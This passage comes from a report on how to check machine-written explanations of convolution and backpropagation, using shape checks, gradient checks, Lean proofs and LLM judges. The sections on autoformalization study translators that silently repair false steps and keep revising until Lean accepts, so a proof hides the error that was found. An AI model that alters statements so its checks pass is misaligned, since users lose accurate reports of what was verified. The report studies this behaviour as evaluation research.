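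The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers could find every error, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a text has 10 easy errors, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, each with a 20% chance. Each reviewer will find about 11 errors, and about 8.5 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 14, but the true total is 20. The easy errors create a large overlap, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

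Blind spots like these are common among experts. Of the ten who reviewed answers about their own papers, only one set out to check the citations. A randomly chosen pair of the ten would have an 80% chance of leaving that expert out. The two experts who checked GPT-4o's answers about a neural-network lecture may also have shared a blind spot, since neither commented on the model's false claim about neurons without a bias.

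The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on formulas and the other on prose, their lists will have little in common. If the lists contain 12 and 10 errors but share only 2, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. Both reviewers should therefore read everything, even if they have different expertise.

It still helps to have reviewers with different expertise, because they are less likely to share blind spots. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed their schema, a model developer and two domain experts labelled the problems in the same set of answers. Of the 49 labels, 20 were used by both the developer and the experts, 15 only by the experts, and 14 only by the developer. For an explanation of backpropagation, one reviewer might be a mathematician and the other a programmer who has written the backward pass.

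Seeded errors can reveal some of the reviewers' remaining blind spots. If both reviewers miss every seeded error in which the sigmoid's slope is evaluated at the wrong point, they have probably missed natural errors of that kind too, whatever the formula's result. But whoever chooses the seeds can include only the kinds of error they have thought of, just as the NASA experts' checklist had no question about invented equations.

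## Can programs check the formulas?

A program can test a formula in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has turned the formula into code. The simplest checks cover only notation, stronger ones compute with the formula, and a formal proof shows that it holds for every value its variables can take. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors such checks find in model-written explanations of convolution, pooling or backpropagation. The wrong formulas in this section are invented examples unless a source is named.

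### Parsing and shape checks

A parser tests whether a formula follows the grammar of the language it is written in. It rejects ⌊(n + 2p − k/s⌋ + 1, the output-size formula for convolution with a closing bracket missing. If the opening bracket is also missing, the parser accepts the result, ⌊n + 2p − k/s⌋ + 1. For the earlier layer with an input 224 wide, a kernel 7 wide, padding of 3 and a stride of 2, this formula gives 227 instead of 112.

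How much a parser catches depends on the language. A LaTeX parser accepts the damaged formula 1β₁, which should be 1 − β₁, because mathematicians write products without a multiplication sign. A Python parser rejects it because Python requires one. Neither parser catches the wrong sign in "w + η × gradient", because the formula is grammatical.

A shape check works out the size of every array and tests whether the sizes fit together. Suppose an explanation gives the input gradient of a layer as Wδ instead of Wᵀδ. If the layer has three inputs and two neurons, W is 2 × 3 and δ is 2 × 1, so Wδ is undefined and the check fails. But the wrong formula passes if the layer has two inputs and two neurons, because W is then square.

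A shape check catches more errors when every dimension has a different size or is written as a letter. If W is m × n and δ is m × 1, the product Wδ exists only when m equals n, so a formula that uses it can't hold in general. Even then, a shape check can't detect a wrong sign, a missing factor of 2 or a sigmoid slope taken at the wrong point, because none of these changes any dimensions.

Software can also hide a shape error. Many numerical libraries automatically repeat a smaller array until it fits a larger one, which programmers call broadcasting. If a network correctly predicts three targets, 1, 2 and 3, the squared error should be zero. But if the predictions form a column and the targets a plain list, PyTorch subtracts every target from every prediction, and the average squared error is 1.33. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a program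 adds a bias along the wrong direction of a table and still produces a plausible result.

### Comparing with a trusted library

A numerical test runs the formula and a trusted library on the same inputs and compares the results. It can catch errors that don't change any shapes, if the tester chooses the inputs well. The earlier 2 × 2 kernel with rows (1, 0) and (2, −1) distinguishes PyTorch's operation from all the faulty versions. A kernel of four ones would miss a flip or an exchange of rows and columns, because neither changes it, so random numbers are a safer choice.

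One random input is usually enough to check a smooth formula. The earlier false rule that the derivative of x² is x² is right only at 0 and 2, and a random number is almost never either. Formulas that round need more tests. The faulty size rule that rounds up and leaves out the +1 gives the right answer for an input 224 wide, but a program that tried every width from 200 to 300 would find that the rule fails for every odd width.

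The tester also has to decide how closely two results must match, because computers round their results. A tolerance of 1% would hide the difference between dividing a sum over 1,000 examples by 1,000 and dividing it by 999.

Testing a formula against a library can give the wrong verdict. PyTorch's *Conv2d* computes cross-correlation, so a correct formula for true convolution would fail the test. GPT-4o's incomplete formula for a neuron, W·x + b, would pass if the tester compared it with PyTorch's *Linear* layer, which computes exactly that.

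### Comparing formulas as algebra

A numerical test covers only the numbers tested, whereas a computer algebra program such as SymPy manipulates the symbols. To compare two formulas, it subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For example, differentiating the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gives e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)². Subtracting the textbook derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), leaves zero, so the two formulas are equal for every z.

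If the difference between two formulas doesn't simplify to zero, either the formulas differ or the program failed to find the right simplification. Substituting a few numbers usually shows which. Some formulas are equal only under conditions that an explanation may omit. For example, √(w²) equals w only when w is positive or zero.

Algebra programs can even miss an error that a weaker check would catch. If the person entering the formulas declares W and δ as ordinary numbers, the program treats Wδ and Wᵀδ as the same expression, because transposing a single number does nothing. The comparison then cannot detect a missing transpose.

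### The gradient check

A gradient check tests a formula for a derivative using only the forward pass. It moves one weight up by a small step h, then down by h, computes the loss each time, and estimates

slope ≈ (loss at w + h − loss at w − h) / 2h.

In the small sigmoid network from the section on backpropagation, w₁ is 0.5. Raising it to 0.51 gives a loss of 0.2700924, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.2643432. Dividing the difference of 0.0057492 by the 0.02 gap between the two weights gives 0.2875, which matches the gradient from the correct recursion. The check therefore shows that 0.3207, which came from taking the sigmoid's slope at the activation, is wrong.

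The check would also have exposed End-to-End Machine Learning's reversed kernel gradient. For the earlier input and kernel, let the loss be the sum of the four outputs. Raising the kernel's top-left weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.04, so the slope is 4, but the reversed gradient has a 5 in that position.

Checking each weight takes two runs of the network, so checking a small network or a random sample of the weights is more practical.

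A gradient check compares the gradient with the code for the forward pass, so it can't show whether that code is right. If a neuron's formula and its gradient both leave out the activation function, they agree and pass the check. The check can also miss an error that has no effect at the chosen numbers. For example, taking a ReLU's slope at the activation instead of the total changes nothing if every total is positive.

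### Step size, rounding and kinks

Moving w₁ only upwards, from 0.5 to 0.51, gives an estimated slope of 0.2869. The error is about 50 times as large as when w₁ is moved in both directions, because the loss curve bends.

The step size matters too. The next table shows two-sided estimates of the slope, computed from losses rounded to six decimal places. The true slope is 0.28747.

| Step h | Estimated slope |
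|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20877 |
| 0.01 | 0.28745 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.0000001 | 0 |

A step of 1 is too large for an accurate estimate because the curve bends too much between the two points. With a step of a millionth or less, the two losses differ by less than the last decimal place, so the estimate depends on rounding. Neural-network programs often keep only about seven significant digits, which causes the same problem. Most computers also offer a format with about 16 digits, which allows much smaller steps.

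A gradient check can also reject an acceptable gradient at a kink, a point where the slope of the loss jumps. Suppose a max-pooling window holds 5 and 5. Raising the first entry by 0.01 raises the maximum to 5.01, but lowering it by 0.01 leaves the maximum at 5, so the estimated slope is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A program that assigns the whole gradient to one entry gives a slope of 1 or 0 for the first entry and seems to fail, although this is an accepted way to handle ties.

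Near-ties cause a similar problem. If the window holds 5 and 5.005, the first entry doesn't affect the maximum, so its gradient is 0. But a step of 0.01 raises it above the other entry, and the check gives 0.25. A step of 0.001 gives the correct 0. Random inputs make exact ties unlikely, and repeating a failed check with a smaller step shows whether a nearby kink caused the failure.

### Who turns the prose into code?

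All these checks except parsing require someone to decide what each symbol means. A translator who knows backpropagation may read Wδ and type the transpose of W from habit. Every check will then pass the corrected formula and miss the explanation's error. A translator can also add an error, for example by typing 1/2x as 1/2*x, which is half of x in Python, where 1/(2x) was intended.

*Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) measured how well models do this kind of translation. The researchers had twelve open models extract the equations, in SymPy's format, from 200 typed answers to one question from the Australian Physics Olympiad, an exam for 16-to-18-year-olds. They counted a translation as correct if another program, the theorem prover Z3, found it equivalent to the equations human examiners had extracted.

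Each model first made a single attempt. In another version, the result was parsed with SymPy, and if the notation was invalid, the model got a warning and another attempt. The warning left the scores of ten of the twelve models unchanged. Z3 error messages with the specific fault, such as an undefined symbol, helped more. The table gives the number of correct translations out of 200 for four of the models.

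| Model | One attempt | Warning based on SymPy | Specific messages from Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 164 | 169 |
| DeepSeek 672B | 169 | 169 | 173 |
| Phi-4 14B | 141 | 141 | 146 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33 | 33 | 61 |

The experiment used SymPy only as a parser, so the result doesn't show that SymPy is bad at algebra. Parsing a wrong equation produces no warning if the notation is valid.

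The two largest models got the best result, 176 out of 200 (88%), by comparing their answers and trying to agree. Thirty of the answers were blank and apparently counted as correct. If so, the models got about 86% of the rest right. The examiners wanted at least 96.5%.

Nine of the 24 remaining errors involved attachments that the models never received. One student's answer contained only the name of an image file, yet according to both models it included v = u + wt and S = ut + ½wt². Apart from the letter w, these are the standard textbook equations for accelerated motion. An algebra program could easily have checked them, but there was no evidence that the student had written them.

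Another of the 24 would not count as an error in a test of explanations. A student wrote S/u = (0.5S/v + w) + (0.5S/v − w). The examiners read this as 0.5S/(v + w) + 0.5S/(v − w), because the student's next line and the units required it, but the model kept the brackets where the student put them. An examiner may reasonably give credit for what a student meant, but someone checking an explanation needs the literal formula, because a learner will use it as written.

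### Formal proof

The strongest check is a formal proof in a proof assistant such as Lean. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. A single proof can cover arrays of every size and networks of every depth.

TorchLean, the system that George and colleagues built, defines neural networks inside Lean. It makes an array's shape part of its type, so Lean rejects a program whose shapes don't fit before the program runs. Broadcasting happens only where the programmer asks for it. The system also includes a proof that backpropagation is correct. Let J be the table of slopes of every output of a network with respect to every input, and let δ be the error signal at the output. The theorem states that the backward sweep computes

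Jᵀδ

for any network built from operations whose own derivative rules are correct. This includes networks in which one value feeds several later operations, so that their error signals must add up. A gradient check can only test the same claim for one network, one weight and one set of numbers at a time.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth operations. Functions with kinks, such as ReLU at 0, need a separate version with extra conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover the fast code that runs on graphics cards, and TorchLean can prove things about only part of what PyTorch offers. Modelling a computer's rounding exactly is slow. In one experiment, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean.

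To check an explanation with TorchLean, somebody would have to write the explanation's formula in Lean and prove that it equals TorchLean's. If the proof attempt failed, the formula might still be right, because the prover may have missed the proof. Showing that a formula is false takes a counterexample, and one set of numbers is often enough.

Formal proof is especially good at exposing missing conditions. The benchmark FormalML, by Yang and colleagues, draws on Lean proofs. One of them shows that a gradient descent step of size η lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient, provided that the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved and η is at most 1/L.

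For the loss w², L is 2, so the theorem covers step sizes up to 0.5. At w = 1 the gradient is 2, so a step size of 0.1 must lower the loss by at least 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The actual decrease is 0.36, from 1 to 0.64. The step size of 1.5 that raised the loss to 4 in the earlier example is outside the theorem's range. A written explanation can omit the limit on the step size, but Lean would not accept a proof of the theorem without some limit, because the theorem would be false.

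In 2025, the best prover that Yang and colleagues tested filled 27% of the gaps in such proofs on its first attempt and 63% within 32 attempts. It filled a third of the hardest gaps, which took a human author five lines to fill, within 128 attempts. All the provers were small models, and these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### The falling cost of formal proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

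Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compiled the proof and ran a separate checking program on it, which confirmed the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard compares the proof with his own project, for which he had £1 million over five years and promised only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s.

The Claude proof may have been expensive. The agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of words), and Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than the £1 million. A smaller experiment better indicates what other people can afford. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to run agents that, in three days, formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes). The derivation of backpropagation for a two-layer network is far easier than either theorem, so a current model could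 probably prove it in Lean at little cost.

Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a nonsensical proof appear to pass. Careful users therefore also inspect a proof's assumptions and run independent checkers.

### Does the formal statement match the explanation?

Lean can confirm that a statement follows from its rules, but not that the statement matches what the explanation said. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the match was easy to check. Humans wrote the one-line goal, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main mathematics library. The thousands of intermediate theorems didn't have to match any textbook, because they only had to lead to the goal. Readers may rely on any formula in an explanation,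 so each one needs a faithful translation into Lean, and often there is no library version to compare it with.

A small change in wording can turn a false claim into a true one. Take the loss w⁴, whose gradient is 4w³. The claim "for every nonzero w, some step size lowers the loss" is true, but "some step size lowers the loss for every nonzero w" is false. A step size of 0.1 takes w from 1 to 0.6, which lowers the loss, but from 3 to −7.8, which raises it, and any other fixed step size also fails for a large enough w. If an explanation makes the false claim and the translator writes the true one instead, Lean will accept a proof. As *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out, a successful proof gives no sign that the statement has changed.

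In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call such repairs "silent correction". To detect it, they took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and used a model to make a false version of each. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or disprove each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly repaired the error.

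The four models trained specially for this task often repaired false steps, probably because their training favoured statements Lean could prove. The one that was best at translating correct steps also repaired the most false ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired far fewer false steps.

One of the repairs was hard to spot. A step began from 3ˣ = 5, and the seeded error changed a later 45 to 51. The translator declared x to be a whole number, although it had correctly allowed any real number in the true version. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a statement that assumes an impossible condition is true whatever it concludes, so Lean could prove this one even though it still contained the false number.

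The benchmark can't detect translations that change a statement's meaning but not whether it is true. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### A missing transpose in a linear algebra course

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and then describes in ordinary language what it checked. The translation silently corrected some of the students' mistakes, including some involving the transpose. In a test with 23 participants in a university linear algebra course, experts judged that the translation had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%).

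In 12 cases the system had repaired a small slip, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply. It was instructed to preserve the student's meaning, even when that was wrong. But Lean rejects statements with mismatched matrix shapes, and the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which hid the error Lean had detected. A translator that checks explanations should report the first rejection to the user before trying anything else.

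Showing users the translation helped. Participants recognised 83% of the changed steps, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. However, they knew what they had meant to write, an advantage that a learner comparing a model's explanation with its translation doesn't have. Participants also tended to look first at the steps the system had flagged, and sometimes missed a changed step that it had marked as correct.

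A faithful translation can also pass verification for a trivial reason. One participant read the comments in the generated Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0.

Researchers are working on ways to test translations automatically. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses round-trip translation between ordinary and formal language to find where the meaning changed. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, match individual phrases with parts of the formal statement, which shows whether and where the two differ. Even human reference translations need checking. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) reports one whose sum differs from the sum in the original problem.

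### Claims that no formula check reaches

Explanations of neural networks also contain sentences that no program can prove right or wrong, because there is nothing in them to calculate. One example is the analogy "Backpropagation passes the blame for an error back through the network," which may help one reader but lead another to think that each weight is responsible for a fixed share of the loss.

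Causal claims usually combine parts that a program can check with parts it can't. One example is "ReLU networks train faster because their gradients don't vanish". A program can confirm algebraically that the ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs. Testing whether these networks train faster requires experiments, and the answer may depend on the network and the data. Testing whether the gradients are the cause requires a further experiment that changes them and keeps everything else as similar as possible. GPT-4o's claim about MaxOut and overfitting has the same structure, so a proof that MaxOut computes a maximum would not settle it.

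Someone can make a vague claim precise enough for a program to test, but the result depends on the wording they choose. For example, "pooling makes the network translation invariant" fails if it means that the output stays the same under every shift, but passes if it means only that the output is less sensitive to some small shifts. A reader who sees only "verified" won't know which version the program tested.

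Formula checks can't find a misleading omission unless they test for the missing information. For example, the update rule w − η × gradient is correct, so a program that tests only this formula will pass an explanation that never mentions the size of η. At best, a program can list the sentences it did not test so that a person or another language model can judge them.

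## Can language models check each other's explanations?

Language models can judge the parts of an explanation that formula checks can't test, such as causal claims and missing conditions. In recent tests they found between about a tenth and three-quarters of the known errors in research papers, depending on the model, the errors and the instructions. They also raise false alarms, and different models tend to miss the same errors. This evidence is indirect, since nobody seems to have tested language models as judges of explanations of convolution, pooling or backpropagation.

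### Setting up a judge

An LLM judge receives a text and an instruction, and returns a verdict, a score or a list of suspected errors. The developer can also supply a trusted reference answer. For example, if an explanation wrongly gives a layer's input gradient as Wδ, the judge can compare it with the Wᵀδ in the reference answer. Without a reference answer, the judge has to derive or recall the gradient, and it may make the same mistake as the writer.

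A judge can work in one pass, or a second model can filter the first one's flags. The filter can remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the first model missed. Suppose a text has 12 errors, and the first model flags 9 of them along with 6 correct passages. If the second model then removes 5 of the false alarms and 1 real error, precision rises from 60% to 89%, but recall falls from 75% to 67%.

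The wording of the instruction also affects how many errors models find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review machine-learning papers containing 145 deliberately inserted errors, mostly contradictions between numbers or statements. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and claims. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

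### The GPT-5 paper checker

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used the two-step design on 2,500 published papers from three leading machine-learning venues. GPT-5 first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second GPT-5 pass removed likely false alarms. Checking a paper cost less than 50 cents.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To measure precision, the team reviewed all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, and inserted six errors into each copy. The checker found an average of 60% of these 90 errors over three runs.

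| Kind of mistake | Share of all flags | Seeded errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Table or figure | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-reference | 5.3% | 53.8% |

Some of the confirmed mistakes are the kind that could appear in a tutorial. One paper stated that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, and the checker correctly rejected this claim. A counterexample constructed for this report uses one matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4). Both are positive semidefinite, but their product has rows (1, −2) and (0, 0), and its quadratic form at (1, 1) is −1.

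The figure of 4.66 is the average number of flags per paper, not of confirmed mistakes. If 83.2% of the flags are right, about 3.9 of them are real mistakes. If those are 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different and rather special samples.

The precision is probably somewhat overstated. All 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker considered potentially serious, which was true of only about a quarter to a third of papers at each venue. Papers like these may contain more mistakes, or clearer ones, than the rest. The study's authors also judged the flags themselves, and they had a reason to hope that their tool was right. Outside reviewers working on a random sample would give a more convincing figure.

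The recall depends on which errors the team chose to seed. Some, such as miscalculations and typos in formulas, took little expertise to find, while others required advanced mathematics. With only 90 errors, the 60% recall has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the margin for the mathematical errors alone is wider.

The checker's corrections also need checking. The checker proposed 207 corrections for 240 of the confirmed mistakes. The team accepted 157, which is 75.8% of the proposed corrections but only 65% of the mistakes. The paper's abstract instead gives 75.8% as the share of the mistakes.

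### What these rates would mean for a tutorial

If an explanation contains 12 wrong formulas, the checker, with a recall of 66.7%, would find 8 and miss 4. With a precision of 83.2%, it would raise about 9.6 flags in total, of which about 1.6 would be false alarms.

An explanation with only one wrong formula could draw just as many false alarms, because false alarms come from the correct passages. On average, the checker would find 0.67 errors and raise 1.6 false alarms, for a precision of about 29%. Most short explanations from current models probably resemble this case more than the one with 12 errors.

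The rates might be better or worse on tutorials for other reasons. Backpropagation is far more familiar than the subject of a new research paper, so GPT-5 may recognise a wrong formula more easily. But many mistakes in papers are contradictions, such as 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. A tutorial may state a wrong formula only once, with nothing nearby to contradict it.

One false alarm came from unusual notation. The checker flagged the use of the letter Z for a list of probabilities, although the paper had defined it that way. A tutorial that uses an unusual but consistent notation for gradients could trigger the same kind of false alarm. In another paper, the software that read the page lost a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error in the paper. Giving the checker the original LaTeX avoids this problem.

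### When the errors are hard to find

GPT-5 did much worse on a benchmark of deliberately difficult errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims while fitting the surrounding text. The model that wrote an error then searched for it in a fresh session, and the team discarded any error the model found. Filtering removed 93% of the errors GPT-5 had inserted. The final benchmark has 713 papers with one inserted error each.

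Five models could then list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 listed the inserted error for 39.1% of the papers and put it first for 9.0%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 listed it for 35.2%, and the other three models for between 19.8% and 23.4%.

GPT-5's 39.1% is consistent with the 60% that Bianchi and colleagues measured, because Xi and colleagues removed as many easy errors from their test as they could, while Bianchi and colleagues kept them. Neither test is a random sample of the mistakes models make in explanations, so neither figure is a good estimate of what share of those mistakes a model would catch.

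### Results for the newest models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the most recent figures. Its benchmark contains 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues are known because the authors corrected them in later versions. These are natural errors, so the benchmark avoids the main weakness of seeding. The table shows six of the eleven models.

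| Model | Issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at medium reasoning effort and the others ran at their maximum. The team used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to determine which reports matched a known issue, and didn't measure whether it favoured the two OpenAI models in the test.

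The benchmark measures only recall, so extra reports don't lower a model's score. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported 2 to 7. On average, fewer than 3 of its 15 matched the benchmark's list. The rest may be real errors that the authors never corrected, or false alarms. A learner checking 15 warnings about a short explanation would need to know which ones were real.

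On average, the models found 50% of the issues in theorems and other formal results, but only 35% of the claims in the prose that went beyond what the mathematics supported. "Pooling makes the network translation invariant" is an overclaim of this kind. Current models would probably do better on an introduction to neural networks, which is much easier than the papers, but nobody seems to have measured how much better.

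*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for text written by models. Experts labelled 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems as valid or invalid, and eleven models then judged the same proofs. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also agreed with the experts'.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
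|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones. It was the second-best model at writing undergraduate proofs and the worst of the eleven at rejecting invalid ones, so skill at writing mathematics does not reliably predict skill at checking it. The team selected plausible proofs that a smaller model was unsure about, which made the test harder than a random sample would have.

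As the last two columns show, GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three-quarters of the invalid proofs but gave wrong or incomplete reasons for a quarter of those rejections. A learner who followed such a review might change a correct line and leave the faulty one alone.

### What a reference answer changes

Giving a language model a correct solution helps it find errors only modestly. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. GPT-4o chose the right step for 54% of the grade-school problems without a correct solution and 64% with one. On harder problems, its score rose from 39% to 44%. Random guessing would have scored 18% on the grade-school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

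"Cannot" is therefore too strong, even for these models from 2024. The scoring was also strict, since a model got no credit if it noticed an error but identified the step after it as the mistake. One model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse when given the solution, falling from 45% to 30% on the grade-school set.

The task is difficult partly because the standard solution may use a different method from the student's. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first correct the student's attempt with as few changes as possible. With this rewrite as the reference, Llama 3.1 405B found the first error in 48% of the harder problems, compared with 40% with the standard solution. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math sometimes left the student's mistake in place and invented later steps to reach the known answer, much like the distorted derivations in the physics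 benchmark.

Judges can also penalise a correct answer for differing from the reference. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared o3-mini's grading with that of teaching assistants in a proof-based course at a private US institution. Two copies of the model, given the marking guide and the instructor's solution, graded each part of 30 students' proofs, and a third chose between their results. On solution quality, the final grade matched the graduate assistants' 67% of the time and the undergraduate assistants' 63% of the time. The two groups of assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time.

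The model and the assistants often disagreed because the model found a real mistake but judged it more harshly. The model also required steps that the course allows students to skip, and sometimes took marks off because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. A judge of machine-learning explanations could similarly penalize xWᵀ + b if its reference uses Wx + b. Its instructions should therefore state the conventions and tell it to accept equivalent forms.

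Models come much closer to human graders when the marking guide is detailed. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026), models graded a computer-vision exam on which 570 students had written code, including a convolutional network from scratch. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61 points. This comparison favors the model, because an average of two graders is a steadier target than a single grader. In a fairer comparison, Gemini 3 Flash still did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 did as well as one, and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

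A cheaper Gemini model marked 1.8 points too low on average with the reference solution in its prompt and 3.3 points too high without it. Changing the grading instructions had a larger effect. Telling the models to be harsh and never give partial credit ruined the grades from 14 of 17 downloadable models, three of which gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 became stricter but still produced usable marks. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same instruction made ten of the downloadable models worse but improved the other seven, which had been too generous.

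These results are encouraging for grading, but the judge can give the right total mark even if it misses one error and reports another that isn't there. The results also concern code, which the judge could compare with a full solution and a breakdown of the marks, and few people who ask how backpropagation works have either.

### Do the writer and the judge share errors?

A judge model can't be relied on to catch an error that it would make itself. For example, a judge trained on web pages like those Perplexity cited in Raschka's weight-decay test might well have approved Perplexity's answer.

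*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in multiple-choice tests, when a judge and the model under test chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it as correct. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when it had chosen a different option.

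Checking an explanation with a different company's model may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often language models err together when choosing the better of two replies. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

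To see what this means, take two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of the cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%. When one judge makes a mistake, the other then makes it too about 60% of the time. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges,

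n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number. For the three leading models, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

The mathematics preprints show a similar pattern. *K2-Horizon* reports that all eleven models missed the same 72 of the 717 issues. If the models had missed issues independently, their individual recall figures imply that fewer than one issue would have been missed by all eleven. Shared training material could explain the overlap, but so could obscure errors that are hard for any reader to find.

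*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another type of automatic judge and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, and concludes that its data aren't enough to separate them.

One result suggests that a model isn't always worse at checking its own work. In the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had inserted and 30.9% of its own. But the three models that had inserted no errors also did worse on GPT-5's errors, by about the same proportion, so those errors seem to have been harder to find in general. However, GPT-5 inserted its errors on purpose. A model that states a false rule by mistake may make the same mistake again when it checks the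 explanation.

Shared errors can also make a judge's measured accuracy misleading. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to highlight wrong passages in mathematics solutions. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the labels used as the correct answers. On one set of problems, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 against those labels, o3 scored 82 and the next-best model scored 71. Supplying the labels gave GPT-5 and o3 an advantage, and any error they both missed counted as correct text. Human raters did give the labels high marks, which is some reassurance.

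### Repeated checks, mixed models and code

Running the same judge several times catches errors that the judge notices only some of the time. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if a specially trained judge approves it in all eight of its runs. If each run independently had a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, a bad proof would pass all eight only 0.4% of the time. But if each run also had a 10% chance of rejecting a good proof, only 43% of the good proofs would pass.

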